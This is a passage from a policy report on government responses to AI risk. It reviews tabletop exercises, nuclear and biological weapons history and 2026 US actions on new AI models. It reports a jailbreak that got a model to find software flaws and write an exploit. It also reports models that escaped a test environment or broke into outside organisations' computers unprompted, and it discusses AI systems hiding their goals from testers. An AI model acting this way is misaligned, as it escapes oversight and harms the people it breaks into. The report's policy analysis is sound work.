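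Even after the attack was confirmed, at least some players in every run argued that the government would need AI to defend against AI-enabled cyberattacks, and they wanted research to continue during the crisis. Smith and colleagues do not list a halt to frontier model training among the measures players proposed. That is weak evidence about what officials would do with a system still in the laboratory, because stopping new training would not have recalled agents that had already spread. It is some evidence, though, that a visible disaster would not automatically produce a moratorium.

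Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so widely. If they were right, the most important decision comes earlier, when the evidence is weaker.

### Exercises with allied governments

Three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France involved more senior officials, with 15 to 20 in each session. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercises, which RAND Europe developed with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The officials played Cabinet members whose government had publicly backed and funded the developer of FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model. In the scenario, criminals were using the model for large-scale cyberattacks.

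The government's position in this scenario is similar in some ways to that of a government facing a misaligned AI, although nobody suspects FlowGPT of having goals of its own. The government has no reliable way to assess the model's risks, so it depends on what the developer chooses to disclose. Acting against the developer would also mean admitting that the government's investment had gone wrong. An American administration that had praised a company as the country's best hope against China would face the same embarrassment. Public funding gives a government something to bargain with, and participants saw it as a way to obtain more information.

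The second turn introduced a competing model with similar capabilities and few safeguards. Its weights were open, so anyone could download and run it. Restricting FlowGPT would therefore no longer solve much of the problem. This resembles the difficulty of pausing alone when a rival is close behind, except that the developer of an open model cannot recall it.

The officials also spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis. Shamir and colleagues report that participants wanted governments to agree on thresholds in advance. Agreed thresholds would be even more useful when an AI system is suspected of misalignment, because a disputed alignment test produces no casualties to settle whether there is a crisis.

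*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants about a different misuse scenario, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The American players disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Focusing on people makes sense if the model is only a tool, but it offers little protection against a model that acts on its own.

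A Canadian workshop considered superintelligence directly. The Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held it in Ottawa on 26 March 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a research organisation. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives discussed possible situations in 2030. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe these as follows:

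- AI progress stalls near its current level.
- More advanced systems remain mostly controllable but leave society vulnerable.
- Two or more actors have controllable superintelligences.
- One actor has the only controllable superintelligence.
- At least one superintelligence is beyond human control.

The recommendations went further than those in RAND's American exercises. One was that no actor should develop AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate and qualified process had found the risk to the world tolerable. Another was that the leading AI powers should negotiate arms-control agreements and consider rules to make sabotage and retaliation predictable, to reduce the risk of sudden escalation. If those powers refused to cooperate, other countries should prepare agreements that the powers could join later.

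The different setting may explain much of this. Workshop participants had a full day to explore several futures, and none had to advise a president within an hour. They also considered a superintelligence that was already uncontrollable, which made prevention much easier to justify. Canada would give up less than the United States by supporting a halt, because it has no comparable lead. The recommendations may still be right, but they do not show what Canadian ministers would do if Washington asked them to support a race.

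### How far to trust the results

Most of the people in the Robot Insurgency exercises were not officials. Smith and colleagues list 50 players:

| Run | Current or former US officials | Analysts from RAND and elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 33 |

Only seven of the 17 officials were current or former principals, the rank that the exercise simulates, and 11 of the 17 played in the same run. In the third run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. A finding that appeared in all four runs therefore had the support of at least one group of experienced officials. If a finding appeared in only two runs, its support among experienced officials could depend heavily on which two.

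RAND also chose the players for their knowledge. It looked first for officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, then for others in national security, and it followed up recommendations from people it had already invited. These players probably understand AI better than most cabinet members, and may also worry more about it or expect more from it. A real committee would include people with no previous interest in AI.

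Players in the same room influence one another, so 50 players in four groups are closer to four observations than to 50. If each group were equally likely to choose either of two options, all four would agree by chance one time in eight. With six runs, as in Two Moonshots, the chance falls to one in 32. Smith and colleagues also adjusted the Robot Insurgency scenario slightly between runs, which sharpened the discussion but made the runs harder to compare.

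RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* also covers 26 games and shares the Business and Civil Society scenario with the economic report. The periods the two reports cover overlap, so some games may be counted in both totals.

Facilitators can influence the results without meaning to. In RAND's exercises, the facilitator chairs the meeting and the organisers write the options that players discuss. If those options include five ways of hardening networks and none of pausing a company's research, players may not think of a pause. The organisers also wanted to find out what capabilities and playbooks were missing, which probably helps explain why players asked for them.

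Organisers may have wider aims too. *Intelligence Rising*, a separate series of games about AI races, belongs to a British charity whose purposes include raising awareness of AI risks. According to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), the facilitators received a fixed rate for games with paying clients and ran about half the games unpaid. A fixed rate gives them no reason to favour a particular outcome, but people who volunteer to run such games probably take the danger seriously and might explain it more vividly than a sceptic would.

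RAND's findings also come from notes rather than counted votes. Notetakers recorded what players asked for and what the discussion implied would be useful, so some of the "desired" capabilities are partly the analysts' inference. Smith and colleagues often report whether an issue arose in one, two or all of the runs, which helps, but readers still can't tell whether nine players agreed on a point or one player kept raising it.

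Because RAND writes both turns in advance, players never discover what their recommendations would have caused. A group can advise sabotaging China and receive the same second briefing as a group that advised calling Beijing. An exercise can avoid this by having an opponent respond to the players' moves. On 21 July 2026, members of two House of Representatives committees played the United States in a Taiwan crisis, while an AI agent played China. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. After the Americans protected their main transport hubs, the agent opened new attacks on the software and services that connect them.

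That design penalises careless choices and records exactly what each side chose. But CSIS's exercise concerned cyber defence, and its agent had learned from Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 past hacking campaigns. Those campaigns are a poor guide to how China's leaders would answer an American proposal to stop developing superintelligence.

Players in a two-hour exercise don't risk losing a city or an election. They could be more willing to attack because no one will retaliate, or more willing to cooperate with China because no one will accuse them of weakness. Since the bias could go either way, readers can't correct for it by assuming that real officials would be more cautious. Most of the exercises also took place before the AI incidents of summer 2026, and officials who remember those incidents may now find a laboratory's warning easier to believe.

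### The exercise that is missing

No published exercise appears to have tested what officials would do about a possibly misaligned AI that its operators still control while a rival is close behind. Two Moonshots includes a close rival but no sign of misalignment. In Robot Insurgency the agents have already escaped, and in Cyber Surprise the system that might be out of control is Chinese.

RAND's loss-of-control games may come closer, particularly the Remote Control scenario. RAND says the games are set in a period when "social legitimacy, economic stability, and technical control might collapse", which suggests a wider breakdown rather than a dispute over whether to keep using a system that still seems to work. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes another of its games, Tsunami, as an exploration of how AGI might change relations between states. That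 game covers the development and use of AGI in general, not one committee's decision.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes plans that would cover parts of the problem. It recommends that a US-led project have crisis plans about as detailed as the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the general US plan for nuclear war from 1961 to 2003. One plan would apply if the project paused training because of an imminent catastrophic risk, another if China had achieved AGI or was about to, and a third if a nuclear-armed adversary threatened to attack. The hardest case combines all three and begins before anyone has decided to pause.

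An exercise on that case could start with a leaked memo, an ambiguous test and a company that insists its system is safe. Organisers could tell some groups that China was three months behind and others that it was a year behind, keeping everything else the same. Each player could write down a recommendation before and after the discussion. Organisers could then see whether the size of the lead affected players' advice and how much the discussion changed it. In some runs the system should turn out to be harmless, so players could not assume stopping it was the right answer.

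Smith and colleagues already plan a comparison of this kind. In future runs of Robot Insurgency, players may be able to attribute the attack quickly, or the country may have better-protected infrastructure, which would help show whether those capabilities improve the response. RAND has run enough two-hour games that a few dozen runs of a suspect-system scenario seem feasible, though finding enough serving officials to take part would be harder.

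## Past decisions about dangerous weapons under rivalry

Unlike decisions made in exercises, past decisions about weapons had real consequences, and historians know how they turned out. In the 1940s American scientists and officials had to judge whether an atomic bomb might destroy the atmosphere, whether to hand nuclear technology to an international authority, and whether to build the hydrogen bomb. Around 1970 the United States gave up biological weapons. Each decision happened only once, so nobody can say for certain what a different choice would have led to.

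### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, a group of physicists met at Berkeley under Robert Oppenheimer to study how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, raised the possibility that its heat would fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, who directed the bomb research in Chicago. The Americans believed they were racing Germany, but Compton later wrote that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

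A fire of this kind spreads only if the heated air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy as radiation. Hans Bethe, another of the Berkeley physicists, soon calculated that the losses would be far too great. Emil Konopinski, Teller and a colleague set out the full argument in 1946, a year after the first test, although some retellings place their report before it. They found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature, even on pessimistic assumptions about nitrogen. The margin narrowed to a factor of about 1.6, but only at temperatures far above those the bombs of the time could produce. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Bethe was more confident, and called ignition "incredibly impossible" in a 1991 interview quoted by a physics forum user called undefined314.

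The best-known part of the story, a numerical limit on acceptable risk, is the least certain. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton, wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of catastrophe had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Compton gives no such figure in his memoir. He writes that he and Oppenheimer agreed nobody should make the bombs without a firm conclusion that they could not ignite the air or the sea. The physics calculation compares two rates of energy flow, so it doesn't produce a probability either. Buck may have misunderstood Compton, or he may have put a number on his confidence in the calculation.

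If anyone did accept a risk of three in a million, that limit was far stricter than any now under discussion for AI. In surveys of AI researchers, the median estimate of extinction risk is often near 5 percent, which is about 17,000 times higher. The comparison is rough because those estimates cover AI in general rather than one test.

Scientists inside the project raised the concern that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, did the calculations and decided that the answer was good enough. According to the physicist Robert Serber, Compton's concern got into a document that went to Washington, where officials kept noticing it and asking about it. The officials could do little except ask. The physicists were right about the atmosphere, but confident calculations by the same community were sometimes wrong. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of about 5 or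 6 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the materials.

Officials today would be in a worse position than those in Washington were then. No known calculation can show that a superintelligent system is safe to run, so officials today could not settle a dispute among engineers by asking for one.

### International control and the Baruch Plan

In September 1945 Henry Stimson, the outgoing Secretary of War, urged President Truman to approach Moscow privately about controlling atomic weapons. He warned that if the United States negotiated with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip", Soviet distrust would grow and a secret arms race would follow. Gordon Arneson, who had worked for Stimson, recalled in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that the cabinet was divided and the idea came to nothing.

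The government chose to make a public proposal through the United Nations. A board of consultants under David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as its leading scientist, drafted the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. The board doubted that inspectors could police national nuclear plants, because the same plant could supply a power station or a bomb. It proposed that an international authority own or control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. Countries would keep only harmless activities, such as using radioactive isotopes in medicine. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, so inspectors would not have to guess its purpose.

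Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by Truman, presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added that violators should face swift punishment that no great power could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only once the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, and then discuss controls.

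Each government had a reason to fear the order of steps the other proposed. Under Baruch's proposal, the Soviet Union would open its territory and reveal its uranium mines while the United States still had the only bombs. If the United States then refused to disarm, the Soviet Union could not make those locations secret again. Under Gromyko's proposal, the United States would destroy its bombs and then have to trust the Soviet Union to admit inspectors. Dividing the exchange into smaller steps would have helped only a little, because the two sides had very different things to give up. The Americans would also still have known how to make a bomb.

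The order of steps was probably not the only obstacle. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One attributes the plan's failure to growing Cold War tension, concern for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. In another, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Stalin also had his own bomb project under way and might have rejected any plan that required him to stop it. At the end of 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American proposal by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet consent.

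An American proposal to freeze AI development while American companies lead would look to Beijing much as the Baruch Plan looked to Moscow. Boudreaux and colleagues contrast that plan with the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they say became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. That suggests an agreement is easier between equals. But if officials wait for China to catch up before making an offer, they lose the period when an American pause would be safest.

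### The hydrogen bomb

In July 1949 the CIA thought the most probable date for a first Soviet atomic bomb was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one the next month. After Truman announced the test in September, Lewis Strauss, one of the five US Atomic Energy commissioners, wrote a memorandum to his colleagues about the hydrogen bomb, or "Super". In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949), Strauss said he believed the memorandum had started the debate about the weapon. American scientists had considered such a weapon since the war, but nobody had a design that worked.

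The commission turned to its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), which met under Oppenheimer on 29 and 30 October. The committee thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the hydrogen bomb within five years. It saw no limit to the bomb's power except the difficulty of delivering it, and thought only a full test would show whether a design worked. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort, and six wrote that the bomb should never be produced. The six did not claim that American restraint would stop the Soviet Union from building one. They argued that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviets ever used the weapon, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be an effective enough reply.

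The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the President to invite other countries to pledge not to build the hydrogen bomb. They thought such a pledge could work even without inspectors, because nobody could be sure of having the weapon without testing it, and instruments would very probably detect a test.

The commissioners split three to two against developing the bomb. In the memorandum that Lilienthal, their chairman, sent to Truman in November (printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*), they agreed that the Soviet Union could probably build the bomb in about the time the United States would need, and that by 1956 it might not add much to the destruction American forces could already inflict. Henry Smyth, who sided with Lilienthal in the majority, noted that a decision to hold back would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead.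 Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controls and to develop the bomb if that failed. Dean feared that publicly renouncing it would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly.

The scientists on the General Advisory Committee thought the United States could tolerate coming second because it already had a deterrent. The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed, and in *The United States Military Position* (1949) they called sole Soviet possession of the bomb "intolerable" and said that American restraint would not prevent others from developing it. The disagreement over the value of second place in RAND's model is the same one.

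Truman asked a special committee of the National Security Council, made up of Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, to advise him. They met him on 31 January 1950 for about seven minutes. According to Arneson, who was there, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it. When his advisers said they could, he replied that the United States had no choice. This account is a recollection, and the question may have mattered less than it suggests. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* reports that Truman complained of being "blitzed" by the military but appears to have had little doubt about what he would decide.

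Whether the Soviet Union could build the bomb was a poor test of whether to proceed. Lilienthal and the two commissioners who voted with him had already accepted that it probably could, so the answer could not help Truman choose between the options. He might have learned more by asking whether the Soviets would refuse a mutual ban, or how much worse off the United States would be if the Soviets got the bomb first.

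Truman's decision was cautious on paper. In a letter to Lilienthal, preserved in the *Papers of Harry S Truman*, he ordered the commission to find out whether the weapon was feasible. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950), the policy review he ordered the same day, raised the question of whether even a feasibility programme would prejudge the larger decision. It did prejudge it because, as the General Advisory Committee had explained, nobody could explore the weapon without building and testing it. By early March, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Truman had secretly ordered an all-out effort, so the intermediate option lasted less than six weeks. A decision only to finish training a suspect model and then see what it can do could become a commitment in the same way.

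The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952. The Soviet Union tested a less powerful thermonuclear device in 1953 and a design comparable to the American one in 1955. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the weapons physicist Herbert York judged that the General Advisory Committee's advice had been basically correct, because by then the United States had a large atomic arsenal and could probably have caught up if the Soviet Union had gone first. According to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*, Oppenheimer changed his mind after Teller's work in 1951 made the bomb look feasible, largely because he thought the Soviets would inevitably build one.

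Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, agreed with the pessimists. He wrote in his memoirs that nothing would have dissuaded Stalin, and that he would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. That makes a successful ban unlikely, but it does not justify the failure to propose one. The New York Review essay points out that neither government ever raised the matter with the other. The commissioners had told Truman that the general principles were so well known that diplomats could discuss them without giving away secrets. Dean's plan would therefore have risked little, perhaps a delay of a few months, and a refusal would have given the Americans better evidence about Soviet intentions than they had.

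### The Biological Weapons Convention

In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons for attack. Officials from the main national security departments had reviewed the subject, and outside scientists such as the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had pressed for a ban. The decision rested mainly on the weapons' limited military value. The United States could already answer an attack with nuclear weapons, and germs were slow and unpredictable on a battlefield. A cheap means of mass killing would also help weaker states more than a superpower. Nixon did not make the decision conditional on Soviet restraint.

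The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American officials knew they could not verify compliance. They accepted the treaty anyway, since they had already given up the weapons and did not expect cheating to do them much harm.

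The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of apparently civilian institutes, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth but could not prove it. A clearer picture emerged only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

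Fourteen years passed between the treaty's entry into force and Pasechnik's defection. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a delay that long would destroy most arrangements that depend on retaliation. American restraint survived because the United States did not want the weapons even if its rival had them, so its restraint did not depend on retaliation. A unilateral pause in AI would be as durable only if officials did not mind coming second, and most of them do.

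Without inspections, the honest side also could not prove that it was honest. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and assumed that the American programme had become more secret. Their belief may have been partly an excuse. Still, an American government that stopped training a dangerous model would need some way to prove it, or Chinese officials could make the same assumption.

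### Where the analogy fails

Scholars disagree about how much these precedents apply to AI. Hatz defends comparisons with nuclear weapons even where the technologies differ, because studying history can also help people avoid policies that will not work and consider ambitious ones. Her defence is reasonable but hard to test, since it treats both similarities and differences as useful. Her review also leaves out works that make no recommendations for AI, which probably excludes some of the strongest sceptics. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a paper about military AI, relies on the nuclear comparison partly because AI researchers already share intuitions about deterrence. Those intuitions make the comparison easy to explain, but they are not evidence that AI would behave like a nuclear weapon.

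Truman could build the hydrogen bomb and leave the question of using it for later, because a bomb does nothing until someone decides to use it. No president has ever used a hydrogen bomb in war. Merely running a misaligned superintelligence may be dangerous, so officials cannot separate having it from using it. Such a system might also hide its defects from the people testing it, which a bomb cannot do. Deterrence worked on governments that feared retaliation, but nobody knows whether an AI could be deterred.

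Private companies now hold AI technology. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission owned the nuclear laboratories and materials, so Truman could start a programme with a letter. A president today would have to persuade or compel companies with shareholders, lawyers and customers abroad. But the commissioners warned Truman that a programme could succeed only if leading scientists supported it, and a Manhattan Project for AI would face the same constraint.

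Software is also much easier to copy than a bomb. A thief who stole the plans for a bomb in 1945 would still have needed uranium or plutonium and enormous factories, so the Acheson-Lilienthal board could base control on mines and plants. A stolen model is already a finished product, although running it at scale takes many chips. Chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, but they don't emit radiation that would help inspectors find them. AI also has no equivalent of a nuclear test that instruments can detect from far away, so the check Fermi and Rabi relied on would be missing. Even so, the secrets of the bomb leaked quickly. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that rivals would stay close behind even a well-guarded AI project, and who therefore rejects plans that leave safety work until just before powerful AI arrives.

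For officials, the most important difference is that a misaligned AI endangers its owner. The Joint Chiefs feared a Soviet hydrogen bomb because the Soviet government would control it. A superintelligence that nobody can control is closer to Compton's problem in 1942 than to Truman's, because Compton had to consider that the winner of the race might destroy everyone. An official who asked about China what Truman asked about the Soviet Union would learn only whether China could build a superintelligence. It would be more useful to ask whether China, or anyone, could control one.

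That shared danger should make cooperation easier than it was over nuclear weapons, but both governments would have to believe in it. Hiroshima had shown everyone what an atomic bomb could do before Baruch spoke, and there is no comparable agreement about the risks of AI. Safety cooperation between nuclear rivals also had limits. Hatz reports a study by Jeffrey Ding of American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Complex techniques were harder to share than simple ones because they required close technical contact and a great deal of trust, as each side risked exposing sensitive information. Methods for aligning a superintelligence would probably be complex too, so a government that hopes to share them in a crisis would have to build working relationships well beforehand.

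## What the US government did when AI systems misbehaved in 2026

In the decisions about nuclear and biological weapons, officials mostly worried about what other people would do with a weapon. American officials had a similar worry in June 2026, when they restricted new AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI because people might misuse them. In July the two companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, which nobody had asked them to do. This is closer to the problem of a misaligned system. None of these models was a superintelligence, so officials did not have to weigh the loss of human control against a Chinese victory.

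| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on voluntary government testing of new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts foreign access to both models, and Anthropic turns them off for everyone |
| 26 June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies only, at the government's request |
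| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents during a test |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts its controls on Anthropic's models |
| 9 July | OpenAI's planned date for the public release of GPT-5.6 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke out of a test environment |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses break-ins at three organisations |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House |
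| 4 October | Trump names the head of the Super Intelligence Force |
| 5 November | The Justice Department announces a task force on AI |

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected partners who would use it to defend their systems. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department sent the company a letter barring it from giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model without a licence. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

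The government was concerned about misuse of Fable, and nobody claimed that the model had pursued goals of its own. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak) and used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit. But administration officials believed the technique unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center,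 later agreed that the company's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. CAISI no longer publishes its assessments, so outsiders have only Anthropic's word for this.

Officials acted within hours on technical evidence that the developer disputed. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the government gave no details in its first call and asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes. This is some evidence that officials would sometimes interrupt a leading American project while competing with China, but it is limited because keeping a powerful hacking tool from foreigners also serves that competition. Officials did not have to choose between safety and the American lead, but they would if the danger came from the system itself.

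Officials' distrust of Anthropic may have influenced the decision as much as the jailbreak did. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns, and officials said they had told it beforehand that this release would be the first test of the new executive order. One official said the company told the government that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to the company denied there was any retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. All these accounts come from unnamed people with an interest in the dispute. If the officials are right, a company that handles its first calls with the government badly could face a harsher response to the same technical problem.

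On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic give Mythos to certain trusted partners and to its own foreign employees, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that he could reimpose the restrictions if the company failed to keep these commitments.

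Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to Fable. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests. The government and the company could test this repair by trying the jailbreak again. A suspension over misalignment could be much harder to end, because if a model suspected of hiding its goals behaved well in a test, that could mean either that the repair had worked or that the model had become better at hiding them.

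The episode also led some European lawmakers to describe Washington's power to cut off access as a "kill switch" and to call for the European Union to secure its own AI. If Washington stopped a dangerous model without warning, allies might start their own projects, which would make a later slowdown harder to arrange.

### Whether the order was legal

Commerce gave two legal grounds for its order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The Export Administration Regulations let it require a company to get a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Officials notify the company in a confidential "is-informed" letter, which takes effect without a public rule.

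The main legal question is whether answering questions with a model counts as exporting it. A customer who sends Fable a prompt receives text, not the model's weights or code. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay on executive power, says it is "a considerable stretch" to call this a release of technology. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that Commerce had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

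Commerce could reply that access gives away part of the technology. A foreign developer can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing AI models to ordinary software. People can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner that version as a release.

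The second ground was also a poor fit, because Commerce applied a rule about military intelligence in particular countries to every foreign national. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority. Sanctions law would probably have been an even weaker basis, because Congress has barred the President from using the relevant emergency powers to control "informational materials".

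Export law also applies only when a foreigner is involved, which would limit its use against a misaligned system. Commerce could use it to keep a model from foreign customers and staff, but probably not to stop American engineers from running the model on the company's own servers. If the system was dangerous to run at all, officials would need another power. In *AI 2027*, the President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down companies' projects, but a real company might contest that in court too. A government that expects to act within hours should settle its authority beforehand, because a judge could suspend a legally doubtful order while the model was still running.

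### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The government's formal policy, Executive Order 14409, was much less strict than its order to Anthropic. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House was ready to sign a nearly identical order in late May and had invited technology executives, but abruptly postponed it. Officials had argued for weeks over how restrictive and how mandatory the programme should be.

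The text that Trump signed, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works as follows:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
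4. The government and the developer together choose partners who will get early access.

The order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing. The threshold covers only cyber capabilities. It would catch some of the most dangerous misaligned systems, since a model needs hacking skills to copy itself to outside computers. But a model that deceived its developers about alignment research could stay below the threshold if its hacking skills were mediocre.

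Agencies had until early August to design the system, but OpenAI wanted to release GPT-5.6 sooner. Two White House offices, one responsible for cyber security and the other for science policy, asked the company to limit the release to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

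OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it gave the model to about 20 companies, all approved by the government, as Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's announcement put this more mildly, saying that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, objected to "the government picking the customers", as CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes him, but not to extensive testing.

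CAISI tested GPT-5.6 further, while OpenAI's technical experts were in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved a broad launch for two days later (*Scoop*, 2026). A White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, described the government's position differently to a House committee that month. According to S&P Global (2026), he said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's procedure. Together, the two statements describe a system that is formally voluntary, but in which a company that refuses may receive a letter like Anthropic's. In a crisis,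 this would let officials act quickly without waiting for Congress. But companies would have to guess what might trigger such a letter, and a company afraid of one might hesitate to report an ambiguous warning about its own model.

### What Congress asked

Kessler told a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on his bureau's budget that the order against Anthropic had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter.

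This was very different from the committee of department heads that RAND's exercises simulate. Commerce did not act alone, since White House and Treasury officials were involved in the dispute with Anthropic, but nobody with a formal duty to represent the armed forces or the diplomats had to agree. If a suspect model needs a response within hours, the decision may again fall to whichever department has a legal tool that works quickly, and that department will tend to see the problem as one its tool can solve.

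Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked Kessler about a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. Kessler would not confirm or deny it. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI makes such assessments. His answer does not make clear whether CAISI had finished assessing the Amazon technique before Commerce sent the letter. This matters because Amazon sells AI services itself, and in a future crisis a competitor could be the first to report a fault. Officials would then need their own experts to check the report quickly.

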